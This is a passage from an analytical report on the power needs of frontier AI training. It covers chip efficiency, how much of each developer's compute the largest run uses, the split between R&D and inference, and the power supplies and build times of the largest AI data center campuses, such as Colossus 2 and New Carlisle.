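Comparing individual sites avoids both problems and gives lower figures. Colossus 1 had 719 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had 1,184 in November 2026, an improvement of 25% a year within one company. The same calculation gives 28% for Abilene and 35% for Lake Mariner, which uses Google's newest TPUs. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's chips, had only 10% more compute per megawatt than the two-year-old Colossus 1.

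None of these figures is fully independent of the chip data, since Epoch AI often calculates a site's computing capacity from its power and the type of chip. The comparison does show how quickly the largest sites adopt better chips, which a list of chips cannot. The efficiency of these sites seems to improve by 25 to 35% a year. This supports EPRI's 33%, though that figure may be slightly optimistic. It provides no support for 52%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that H100-equivalents are based on every chip's rated 8-bit speed, so they leave out the gain from switching formats.

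### Why better chips may not save power

In EPRI's formula, raising the efficiency gain from 33% to 52% a year halves the power required for the largest training run in 2030. This is correct if the developer has already decided how much compute to use, as it might have if it has run short of good training data or no longer expects much from a larger run.

A developer limited by money would behave differently. It would buy as many chips as its budget allowed and run all of them, since a year's electricity for a GB200 costs less than a twentieth of its share of the rack. If a gigawatt of computing equipment always costs about the same, the budget determines the power and the chips' efficiency determines only how much computation the power provides. With spending growing 2.4-fold a year, power would also grow 2.4-fold. Adding EPRI's middle rates for efficiency and run length gives

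2.4 × 1.42 × 1.15 ≈ 3.9,

which is close to the historical growth in compute.

The cost per gigawatt seems fairly stable. Based on figures from Pilz and colleagues, the hardware at Colossus 1 cost about $23 billion per gigawatt of facility power in March 2025. Epoch AI's typical cost later that year works out to about $20 billion. Each new chip also draws more power, so replacing H100s one for one with B200s requires a larger power supply.

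## The share of a developer's power used by its largest run

OpenAI ended 2025 with about 1.9 GW of computing capacity. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, needed a cluster of roughly 250 to 290 MW, so most of the company's chips must have been running experiments, training other models and serving ChatGPT users while Astra trained. A developer that wants a 5 GW run will also need power for this other work. The amount depends on the share of its chips it is willing to use for one model.

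### Two shares and how they relate

That share has two common meanings. The annual share is the run's part of all the computing a developer uses in a year. The power share is the part of the fleet's power that the run takes while it lasts. The power share is larger, because the annual share also counts the months when the run isn't happening. For a fleet that stays the same size,

power share = annual share × 365 ÷ run length in days.

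GPT-4.5 is the best-documented example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which multiply to roughly $400 million. OpenAI's compute bill for the year was about $6.8 billion, of which $3 billion went to training, about $2 billion to research and $1.8 billion to inference. The annual share was therefore

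$0.4 billion ÷ $6.8 billion ≈ 5.9%,

and if the run lasted 100 days, the power share was

5.9% × 365 ÷ 100 ≈ 21%.

OpenAI needed a fleet only five times as large as the GPT-4.5 cluster. Mistaking the 6% for a share of power would put the multiple at 17. The result depends on the run's length. At the same cost, a 90-day run would have taken 24% of the fleet and a 165-day run 13%.

The share depends on when the run took place, because OpenAI's fleet tripled in 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At a steady growth rate, the fleet would have averaged about 0.36 GW. A cluster of 63,000 H100s needs around 92 MW of IT power, which is 25% of that average, 46% of the January fleet and 15% of the December fleet. Epoch AI thinks the run probably lasted from May to September, so 25% is about right by this method.

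The gap between 21% and 25% is smaller than the uncertainty about the cluster. It probably arises because Epoch AI calculates a larger OpenAI fleet at the end of 2024 from spending (506,000 H100-equivalents) than from power (384,000).

A run's share of the fleet's power also differs from its share of the fleet's computing capacity, because developers train their largest models on their newest chips. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell GPUs were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 14% of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, but they needed only about 210 MW of IT power, or 11% of the fleet's.

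### How much research compute goes into final runs

Few developers reveal enough to calculate either share. It is easier to find a related figure, the share of a company's research and development (R&D) compute spending that goes to the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated it for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies disclosed their R&D compute spending in the filings for their January 2026 IPOs, and both publish most of their models.

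Denain and Wu converted each model's training compute into chip-hours, assuming 15 to 35% utilization in pretraining and less in reinforcement learning, and multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They estimated the uncertainty in the result using a simulation with 50,000 random draws. Because a company pays for computing some months before a model comes out, they compared each year's spending with the models released in a 12-month period that began one quarter later.

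| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The rest of the R&D spending went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, basic research and unreleased models.

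MiniMax's higher share comes largely from one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose final run had an uncertain cost of between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, but this is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to have higher shares because they can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax's share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. If the idea is right, the developers with the largest runs should have the lowest shares.

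These figures are shares of R&D spending and cover all of a company's final runs, so the largest run's share of the whole fleet is smaller. OpenAI's final runs accounted for 10% of its R&D spending and 7% of its total compute spending. Most of the spending on final runs went to GPT-4.5.

Spending is also an imperfect proxy for power. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so a dollar of research buys less computation. This affects counts of operations much more than counts of gigawatts, because a chip left idle while someone fixes a failed job still takes up power capacity. Price differences are a bigger problem. In 2025 Anthropic spent 42% as much on compute as OpenAI, yet by Epoch AI's figures it finished the year with about 74% as much power. It may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and Amazon's and Google's chips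 may be cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. Either way, a share of spending could differ from a share of power by a factor of almost two if a developer trains its largest model on its most expensive chips.

Unreleased models can instead make the estimated share too low. If a developer trains a very large model and abandons it, the method counts that run as research, though it needed just as much power in one cluster. The estimate also depends on how OpenAI spread its costs. The company reported $1 billion of research compute "amortized" over several years, and Epoch AI's $2 billion figure assumes two years. If the period was four years, OpenAI's compute bill was $8.8 billion and GPT-4.5's annual share was 4.5%.

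The OpenAI estimate's largest weakness is that it covers only one year, which was unusual because GPT-4.5 was very large for its time. In 2025, by Epoch AI's account, OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose to about $9 billion, while GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. That run's share of R&D spending was therefore probably below 5%. Astra was a much larger run, but OpenAI's fleet had grown even faster. Outside forecasts cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) give OpenAI 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, which implies a little over 3 GW in mid-2026. Astra's 210 MW would have been 11% of the fleet in January and 6 or 7% in July. These shares are minimums because OpenAI trained Astra on "more than" 100,000 GPUs, but the power share of its largest released model seems to have fallen by half or more since GPT-4.5.

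### Research against serving users

Most of a fleet's remaining power goes either to other research or to inference. Company disclosures now give this split for several developers:

| Developer | Period | R&D | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | most | less than a third |
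| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |

The 2025 figures for Anthropic and the two Chinese companies are calculated from dollar amounts that Epoch AI collected. Anthropic's amounts, reported by *The Information*, were still projections in December, and Epoch AI estimated the inference portion from the company's gross margin.

The 2026 figure is better evidence because it comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year and estimated that less than a third of this went to serving customers. The research firm Sacra puts compute and infrastructure expense at $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in the previous two quarters combined. The prospectus figures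 do not measure gigawatts, though, because the price of compute varies with the length of the contract. Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than capacity under long contracts.

It isn't always clear which company's fleet a chip belongs to. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. Counting them may increase OpenAI's fleet by up to a quarter. Anthropic pays for the equivalent chips at Amazon and Google and counts them in its fleet. Counting Microsoft's chips the same way would raise the inference share in OpenAI's row, but OpenAI could not use them for a training run because it cannot reassign them.

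### Why training and inference might stay in balance

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), Ege Erdil argues that neither training nor inference should crowd out the other's use of chips. He began by comparing how much computation each required. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers trained models of that period on around 10 trillion tokens, and training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. Training a model therefore took nearly as much computation as a year of inference.

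Erdil's explanation is that developers can trade training compute against inference compute. They can train a small model on far more data than usual, which takes more compute at first but reduces the compute needed for every later answer. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* lists similar methods, including distillation, where a small model learns from a large model's output. Developers can also make the opposite trade by letting a weaker model reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. As a rule of thumb, ten times more training compute reduces inference compute by a factor of about ten at the same quality.

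Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. It could use 10 for each and offer users the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. Raising the smaller amount by some percentage cuts the larger one by a similar percentage, which reduces the total until the two are equal.

The exchange rate need not be one to one. If *β* factors of ten in extra training compute save *α* factors of ten in inference, the cheapest way to reach a given performance is to spend

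*α* ÷ (*α* + *β*)

of the total on training. The reason is that a small step along the trade-off adds an amount proportional to *βT* to the training bill *T* and removes one proportional to *αI* from the inference bill *I*. At the cheapest point these cancel, so *αI* = *βT*. If tenfold training saved a hundredfold in inference, for example, training should get two thirds of the compute. For one bill to be ten times the other, the exchange rate would have to be ten to one, and Erdil found no evidence of rates that extreme.

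Erdil's argument compares training with inference, but it is unclear whether experiments count as training. If a larger final run needs proportionally more experiments, they are part of the cost of training, and spending on inference should balance spending on all R&D. That fits the disclosures fairly well. If experiments are a separate cost, spending on inference should balance spending on the final run alone. This prediction clearly fails, because GPT-4.5 cost $400 million in a year when OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference. The argument is therefore useful for predicting how much of a fleet goes to research, but not for predicting the size of the largest run.

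### What the growth of agents has done

AI agents are a hard test for the theory because an agent working on a programming task for hours generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question, and developers have to pay for that text each time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses the worry that these costs will last, because a developer cannot spread them over many users as it can training costs. The article argues in response that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. But users who always want the best model may spend the savings on harder tasks.

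In OpenAI's figures, inference rose from 26% of compute spending to about half in a year, as expected. In Anthropic's, the inference share fell from 40% in 2025 to less than a third in early 2026, even though Anthropic's business grew with coding agents more than any other large developer's.

Anthropic did this without serving fewer people. A third of $8.9 billion is about $3 billion in six months, so it may have been spending on inference at up to 2.2 times the 2025 rate. Its revenue grew much faster, to around ten times its 2025 quarterly average. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter. Agents brought in so much money per chip that the company could expand research even faster than inference.

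At the two large American developers, then, neither side of the balance has been more than about three times the other. This fits Erdil's prediction, but the prediction is loose, and older data from other companies also fit it. EPRI cites a 60/40 split between inference and training in Google's machine-learning energy use around 2020, and a 70% share for inference at Facebook. Z.ai is outside the range, at 20 to 1 in favor of research, but it had few paying users, and Erdil's model assumes that developers know their demand in advance.

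Agents could still increase inference's share of a developer's power. Developers may run out of ways to save compute on inference, and would then have to meet growing demand with more chips. EPRI warns that slower growth in training runs would also raise inference's share, because the next model would no longer need so much more compute than the models already serving users.

### The fleet behind a 5 GW run

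Dividing a run's power by its share of the developer's total power gives the size of the fleet the developer must have. EPRI's middle forecast reaches 5 GW in spring 2029, so the last column of the table shows how fast OpenAI's fleet would have to grow to be large enough for a 5 GW run by then. OpenAI's 1.9 GW is probably IT power, so the calculation treats it as about 2.5 GW to include cooling and losses.

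| Power share of a 5 GW run | Fleet | Annual share if the run lasts 200 days | Fleet growth per year, from OpenAI's at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 GW | 5.5% | 2.5-fold |
| 20% | 25 GW | 11% | 2.0-fold |
| 50% | 10 GW | 27% | 1.5-fold |

Developers' past behavior best matches the upper two rows. If R&D takes half of a developer's compute, and final runs take 10 to 23% of R&D compute, then all final runs together use 5 to 11% of the year's total. A single 200-day run that used all of that compute would take 9 to 21% of the developer's power while it ran.

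One company's power could conceivably grow as fast as the table requires. OpenAI tripled its power in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI reports an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Such growth is harder to reconcile with forecasts for the whole industry. A 50 GW fleet would be half of the 100 GW that EPRI considers plausible for all AI worldwide in 2030, and EPRI expects several developers to be training at up to 5 GW each. If five developers each used 10% of their power for a 5 GW training run, they would need 250 GW in total.

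The leading developers could get a larger share of the world's chips than they have now. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the operational total at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20%, grow a third faster than the world total and reach 40% in two and a half years. A developer with 20 to 25% of 100 GW would have 20 to 25 GW. A 5 GW run would take 20 to 25% of that fleet, about the same share as GPT-4.5 took of OpenAI's. A 9.5 GW run, EPRI's middle forecast for 2030, would take 40 to 50%. That would depart from OpenAI's practice since GPT-4.5, so the upper half of EPRI's range looks doubtful unless developers change how they use their chips.

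Developers could raise this share quickly. A company that raised it from 10 to 50% would multiply its largest run's power by five without building anything. That is equivalent to about 20 months of growth at EPRI's middle rate. If OpenAI has 12 GW of IT power at the end of 2027, or around 16 GW with cooling, it could in principle start a 5 GW run by using a third of its fleet. It would have to give up experiments, revenue or both for several months. So far the leading developers have preferred not to do this, but a rival's success with a much larger model might persuade them.

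### One dominant site or many

The share also varies between developers because their fleets differ in size and layout. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity at the end of 2025 with a cluster the size of Astra's.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Share an Astra-sized cluster would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 14% |
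| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 16% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 21% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 25% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 41% |

The estimates vary in reliability. OpenAI disclosed its own power, but the figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a leaked memo from OpenAI, a competitor. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of each company's computing goes to its AI lab and how much to advertising, recommendations or cloud customers.

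SpaceXAI has the smallest fleet, so it has to use a larger share of it to match the others. Its layout makes that easier, because its two Memphis sites held about 550,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 90% of its total, mostly in chips of a few closely related types. When xAI trained Grok 3, it had just finished the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 and gave the run essentially the whole site. Inference would have competed for those chips much less than at OpenAI, which had far more users.

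A share that high may not last, even at SpaceXAI. The company now rents much of its capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, under agreements that run to May 2029, according to the filing that Willison quotes. This leaves SpaceXAI with fewer chips for its own use, so Grok 5's share of the remaining capacity rises even though the run draws no more power. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI could recover the chips for a larger run, but not quickly.

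Anthropic's computing is spread across many sites, several owners and four families of chips. At the end of 2025, its largest campus, in Indiana, had over 600 MW of the company's estimated 1.4 GW. A training run confined to that campus could have used at most about 43% of the company's power, and less when some of the chips there were serving users. Adding chips from elsewhere would have meant training across long distances and probably mixing Amazon's chips with Google's or Nvidia's in a single run, with faster chips often waiting for slower ones.

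Because Anthropic has many sites, it can clear most of one campus for training by moving users' requests to other sites, if they have room. A developer with a single large campus has to keep serving its users from that campus. Anthropic's prospectus describes the software that assigns work to different chips and cloud providers, which took years to build.

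## The largest AI campuses and how they get their power

A training run at a single site can use only the power available there. Several companies now describe their campuses as gigawatt-scale, but that can mean a company has announced a gigawatt of capacity, obtained permits for it, started building it, energized it (connected the equipment to a working power supply), or begun to draw that much power. Getting from the first stage to the last takes years, and much of the announced capacity never becomes available.

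### From an announcement to a running gigawatt

Crusoe, which built OpenAI's Abilene campus, and the pipeline company Tallgrass advertise a site in Wyoming as scalable to 10 GW, a description that doesn't commit them to a date or a customer. Epoch AI includes a planned data center in its ranking only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. The largest planned total for any site in its November 2026 ranking is about 2.3 GW of IT power. The sites Epoch AI misses are mostly small, so it is very unlikely that anyone is building 10 GW in Wyoming yet.

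Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers 377 proposals since 2021 for campuses of more than 100 MW. Of the projects proposed between 2021 and 2024, 12% had early phases running, another 37% were moving ahead, and the other 51% were uncertain, delayed, stalled or canceled. The institute expects companies to build half of all the proposals, and half of those to reach full power, so it counts on a quarter of the planned power. That estimate is a little low, because a campus that stops at 60% of its planned size still uses electricity. But the 2025 proposals alone totaled 181 GW, twice the 2024 figure, and even a more generous estimate would leave most of that unbuilt.

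The power figure for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana depends on which stage of the project is counted. Meta has announced up to 5 GW, and Uptime Institute lists the project at 7 GW. Epoch AI tracks construction that should reach 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.0 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. A timeline that Epoch AI published in June 2026 shows the site still without computing capacity in December 2026.

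One company's plans can also include capacity at different stages. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX wants to add about 13 GW of data center capacity in 2027. They had identified sites for more than 9 GW of it and found 3.6 GW under construction, the only part that would pass Epoch AI's test. They think the full plan is possible, and they sell the data behind that judgment.

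Large AI data centers typically draw an average of 60 to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, so a campus with a gigawatt of energized capacity usually draws less than a gigawatt. Colossus 2 had about 1.74 GW of facility power in late November 2026 and should average 1.0 to 1.4 GW. New Carlisle would average 0.75 to 1.0 GW. Colossus 2 is probably the only AI campus that averages at least a gigawatt, though the capacity estimate is uncertain enough to leave some doubt.

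### The leading sites

The table combines Epoch AI's newest figures for current IT power with its early November projections. The last column lists each site's main current or planned sources of electricity.

| Site | Owner | Users | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW, 2027 | Own gas plant and batteries; large grid link in progress |
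| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW, 2028 | Grid |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | No further growth listed | Grid and on-site gas |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | About 880 MW, due October 2026 | Grid and on-site gas |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | About 370 MW | 2,263 MW, 2028 | Grid |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | None listed | 1,750 MW, 2028 | On-site gas |
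| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | None listed | 1,632 MW, 2028 | New gas plants, solar |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 | OpenAI | None listed | 2.0 million H100-equivalents, 2028 | Gas, nuclear, solar |

Two of these power figures are estimates based on computing capacity. Epoch AI's June timeline put Fairwater Wisconsin at about 450,000 H100-equivalents from spring 2026. That would require about 370 MW at the ratio of Microsoft's sister site in Atlanta, which has 1,209 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The same timeline put Prometheus at a million H100-equivalents in October 2026, which would require about 880 MW at the site's present ratio. Prometheus had 770,000 in late November.

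Prometheus also shows how unsettled such estimates are. In June, Epoch AI credited it with 760,000 H100-equivalents, a world record at the time. Epoch AI's early November summary did not list it among the five largest campuses by computing capacity, although the fifth had only 637,000. By the end of the month, it was back in fourth place. Epoch AI's researchers probably revised their estimates, since Meta is unlikely to have removed and reinstalled a hundred thousand chips.

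What counts as a single site is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI lists an expansion at Abilene separately because Microsoft, not Oracle, will own the chips. The expansion should reach 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027. It would need 1.2 GW of IT power with the chips now used at Abilene, and less with newer ones. Together, the two parts of the Abilene campus could approach 2 GW, more than New Carlisle's planned total.

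Almost all sites of this size are in the United States. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counted three Chinese sites among the 60 largest that Epoch AI tracked as of July. The largest site outside the United States by current power is DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, with 473 MW in early November. The Abu Dhabi site is due to start with 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and grow eightfold by 2028. It is part of a campus for which the Emirati company G42 and its partners have announced 5 GW.

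Gigawatt campuses are unusual even among large AI sites. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency counted 93 large "AI factories" with a combined projected capacity of around 50 GW. That averages about 540 MW each when complete.

### Colossus 2: gas first, grid later

SpaceXAI's two Memphis campuses began with their own power plants. When Colossus 1 started up in 2024, it had an 8 MW grid connection and about a dozen gas turbines for the rest of its load, according to Latitude Media. This let the company bring new computing capacity online in 122 days. The company later added at least 20 more turbines, and local officials permitted some of them until 2027.

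The company repeated the method at Colossus 2 on a much larger scale. The data center is in Memphis, but its main power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In early 2026, the civil rights organization NAACP counted 27 turbines there, able to generate up to 495 MW. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines by July, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged. The plant's capacity was then about 1,775 MW, comparable to that of the largest power plants in Mississippi.

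SpaceXAI chose portable turbines because the grid could not deliver enough power on the company's schedule. It was in a hurry because of the revenue at stake. Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a gigawatt of capacity that starts running a year early would bring in $10 billion to $12 billion.

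Mississippi decided that portable equipment, including the turbines, could run for up to a year without an air permit. The NAACP sued in April 2026, arguing that the company was operating an unpermitted power plant. The US Department of Justice moved to join the case on the company's side and asked the court to dismiss it, citing AI innovation and national security. If the year is counted separately for each turbine, the oldest, from late 2025, would already be near the limit.

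Permanent turbines should take over part of the load. Stribling reports in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven* that state regulators voted unanimously to let xAI install 41 of them. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* puts their combined capacity at 1.2 GW and quotes SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, promising President Trump that the company would develop 1.2 GW as its supercomputer's "primary source" of power.

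The grid has so far supplied a small share of the power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) cites a report that the city utility supplied less than 160 MW to the two Memphis campuses together. In August 2026 the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company for the region, approved a request from a SpaceXAI affiliate for more than 100 MW. The affiliate will buy directly from TVA, and SpaceXAI will build the transmission lines and transformers. On 29 November Musk wrote that the company was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA at 500 kilovolts, a voltage for long-distance transmission, and that the link would add almost a gigawatt. His post did not say when power would start to flow.

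The next table sets these supplies against the campus's needs, with Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.4.

| Colossus 2 | Power |
|---|---|
| Facility power, November 2026 | 1.74 GW |
| Gas plant in July 2026, with 69 temporary turbines | 1.78 GW |
| The 41 permanent turbines | 1.2 GW |
| New TVA link, by Musk's account | almost 1 GW |
| Facility power planned for 2027 | 2.14 GW |

With all its computers running at once, the campus in November would have needed nearly all the power that the plant, as it stood in July, could produce. That would have left almost no spare turbines, although a typical average draw would have left several hundred megawatts spare. The permanent turbines alone could not run the campus at full load. With the TVA link, they would supply a little under 2.2 GW, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects the finished campus to need. On these figures, the company could remove the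 temporary turbines once the permanent turbines and the TVA link are both working.

It may prefer to keep them and add more chips. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe new buildings in Memphis and just south of the state line, as well as plans to move mobile turbines between sites. They write that SpaceX now builds so fast that it often finds power for a building during construction. By their count, the company controls more than 8 GW of power for more than 9 GW of data centers. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Musk announced two more data centers in Southaven in late October.

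Batteries are the other unusual part of the supply. A July 2026 satellite image showed 720 Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery*. By November, Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated the installation in progress at 5.9 GWh. Fully charged, it could run the whole campus at maximum power for about 3.4 hours. The batteries can replace a failed turbine's output until another starts, and absorb rapid swings in a training cluster's load. They do not generate power, so they do not raise the average power available for a training run.

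### Supply plans at the other campuses

Meta relies on new gas plants for Hyperion but leaves much of the work to Entergy, the regional utility. Uptime Institute lists natural gas and solar as the proposed sources and classes them as off-grid energy. That label seems wrong for at least part of the supply, because Entergy is involved in the campus's multibillion-dollar power project. Entergy had promised that its other customers would not pay for the project, but Harress reports that its officials had backed away from that promise by November 2026. Some of the cost of a campus can therefore fall on households that don't use it. A company avoids this when it pays for its own turbines, as SpaceXAI did.

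Hyperion is also taking longer than the Memphis campuses to get from groundwork to operation. Epoch AI's timeline for the site begins in December 2024, two months before its timeline for Colossus 2. Since then, SpaceXAI has energized more than a gigawatt, while Meta has not yet reached its first gigawatt.

New Carlisle and Fairwater Wisconsin connect to the local utility's grid, which is the more conventional approach. Abilene and Prometheus draw power from both the grid and gas generators on or near the campus. Stargate New Mexico depends on its own gas generation, so to reach 1,750 MW in 2028, its developers must finish a large power plant as well as a data center.

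Large technology companies also sign power purchase agreements, contracts to buy the output of a wind or solar farm. Cleanview's founder, Michael Thomas, says in Latitude Media that these are still the industry's most common power strategy. But the farm may be far from the data center and generates only when the weather allows. The campus still draws its electricity from the local grid at every hour, so an agreement for a gigawatt of solar power does not make a gigawatt campus possible. According to Thomas, Amazon and Meta are also developing large gas plants next to their biggest data centers for reliability. Microsoft and Google have put more effort into matching their consumption with clean energy.

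Other deals will take longer to deliver power, and some may never do so. Restarting the Three Mile Island nuclear plant under Microsoft's agreement will take a few years, but Thomas considers it almost certain to deliver. He is much less confident that nuclear fusion or small modular reactors will produce power in time to matter.

The largest proposed campuses rely most on their own power plants. According to Uptime Institute, two thirds of the data centers proposed in 2025 would use only grid power. The seven largest campuses in its data, at 4.5 to 11 GW each, would instead generate a combined 45 GW on site, and all seven plans include natural gas. The largest, an 11 GW campus in Amarillo, Texas, would also use nuclear, solar and wind power. The Abu Dhabi campus, another of the seven, would use nuclear, solar and gas.

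Developers have proposed a total of 177 GW of gas generation for data centers' own use, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). The advocacy group expects renewables to provide less than 20% of the energy from all current proposals for data centers' own generation by 2032. As with the campuses, the 177 GW consists largely of announced projects. The Southaven plant is so far the clearest case of a developer generating more than a gigawatt for one AI campus.

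### How long a campus takes to build

Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less. Campuses finished since then support this. Amazon's New Carlisle site was corn and soybean fields in early 2024, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. By autumn 2025, seven buildings there used about 525 MW. In late March 2026, the campus had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to roughly 1.05 GW of facility power, so Amazon needed about two years to reach a gigawatt.

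SpaceXAI was faster with Colossus 2, which passed a gigawatt of facility power between April and June 2026, when its IT power rose from 490 to 946 MW. That was 14 to 16 months after the start of Epoch AI's timeline for the campus, at the end of February 2025.

Epoch AI measures such build times using three milestones: the start of visible land clearing or construction, the first sign of operation, and the point at which facility power reaches 1 GW. These dates are approximate. Researchers usually cannot see computers being switched on, so they assume that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. Permits and clear satellite images appear at irregular intervals, so a campus may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time the researchers see that it has passed 1 GW. An error of a few months would matter for a ranking of builders,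 but it would not change the finding that two years is enough.

Adding a building to an existing campus takes much less time. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SpaceX finished a building at Colossus 2 in about five months and expect the next, just across the state line, to take about four. This is partly because the roads, gas pipelines and substations from the first phase are already in place and the workforce is already on site. These times cover only the data center itself, and a building finished this quickly can easily be ready before its power supply.

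The companies that build fastest also don't necessarily add the most capacity. In the year to late 2025, Amazon's cloud business added 3.8 GW of data center capacity across all its sites and Microsoft added 2 GW, Latitude Media reports, while xAI added about 1 GW. xAI's advantage was that it put its capacity in one city, where a single training run could use it.

### The record for power at one site

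The ten-month doubling of the record for site power, which Epoch AI reported in September 2026, comes from several campuses. In Epoch AI's related list of records for computing capacity, the lead changed seven times between August 2024 and May 2026, among sites belonging to Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

The newest data point is above the trend. Power rose ninefold in under 27 months, from 139 MW at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1,246 MW at Colossus 2 in November 2026, doubling every eight and a half months. This comparison probably overstates the pace, because Colossus 1 held the record for computing capacity in 2024, but a site with less efficient chips may have had more power.

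Site power is also growing faster than the power used by training runs, which Epoch AI said in 2025 was doubling every year. Colossus 2 could power about six runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's at once. If both trends continued for two more years, the largest campus could power about eight of the largest runs at once.

Projects under construction suggest that growth in the power capacity of the largest AI campus will slow. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned campus that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If the record rises from 1,246 MW to that level by May 2028, its doubling time will be more than 20 months. If it instead doubled every ten months, as in the earlier trend, it would reach about 4,200 MW by then.

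Some of the gap will close because the list cannot include campuses that nobody has started. If a company can build a gigawatt in 15 months, it could begin in early 2027 and still finish before Fairwater. Fast expansions of existing campuses are even harder to predict. Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW for Colossus 2 in 2027, only 285 MW above the current figure, and SpaceX is already adding buildings. Still, closing the whole gap would take nearly 2 GW of IT power beyond the largest known project, plus the power plants to run it. The record will probably fall behind its trend in 2028.

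### Are the sites large enough for the forecasts?

EPRI forecasts that the largest training run will need 1 to 2 GW of facility power in 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin should have about 2.7 GW of facility power that year, New Carlisle 2.3 GW, Colossus 2 2.1 GW and Hyperion 2.0 GW. A developer could therefore fit a run of any size in EPRI's range on one campus if it gave the run most or all of the chips there. The campuses are also ahead of the trend described by Pilz and colleagues, who projected that the leading site would reach 2 GW in June 2028.

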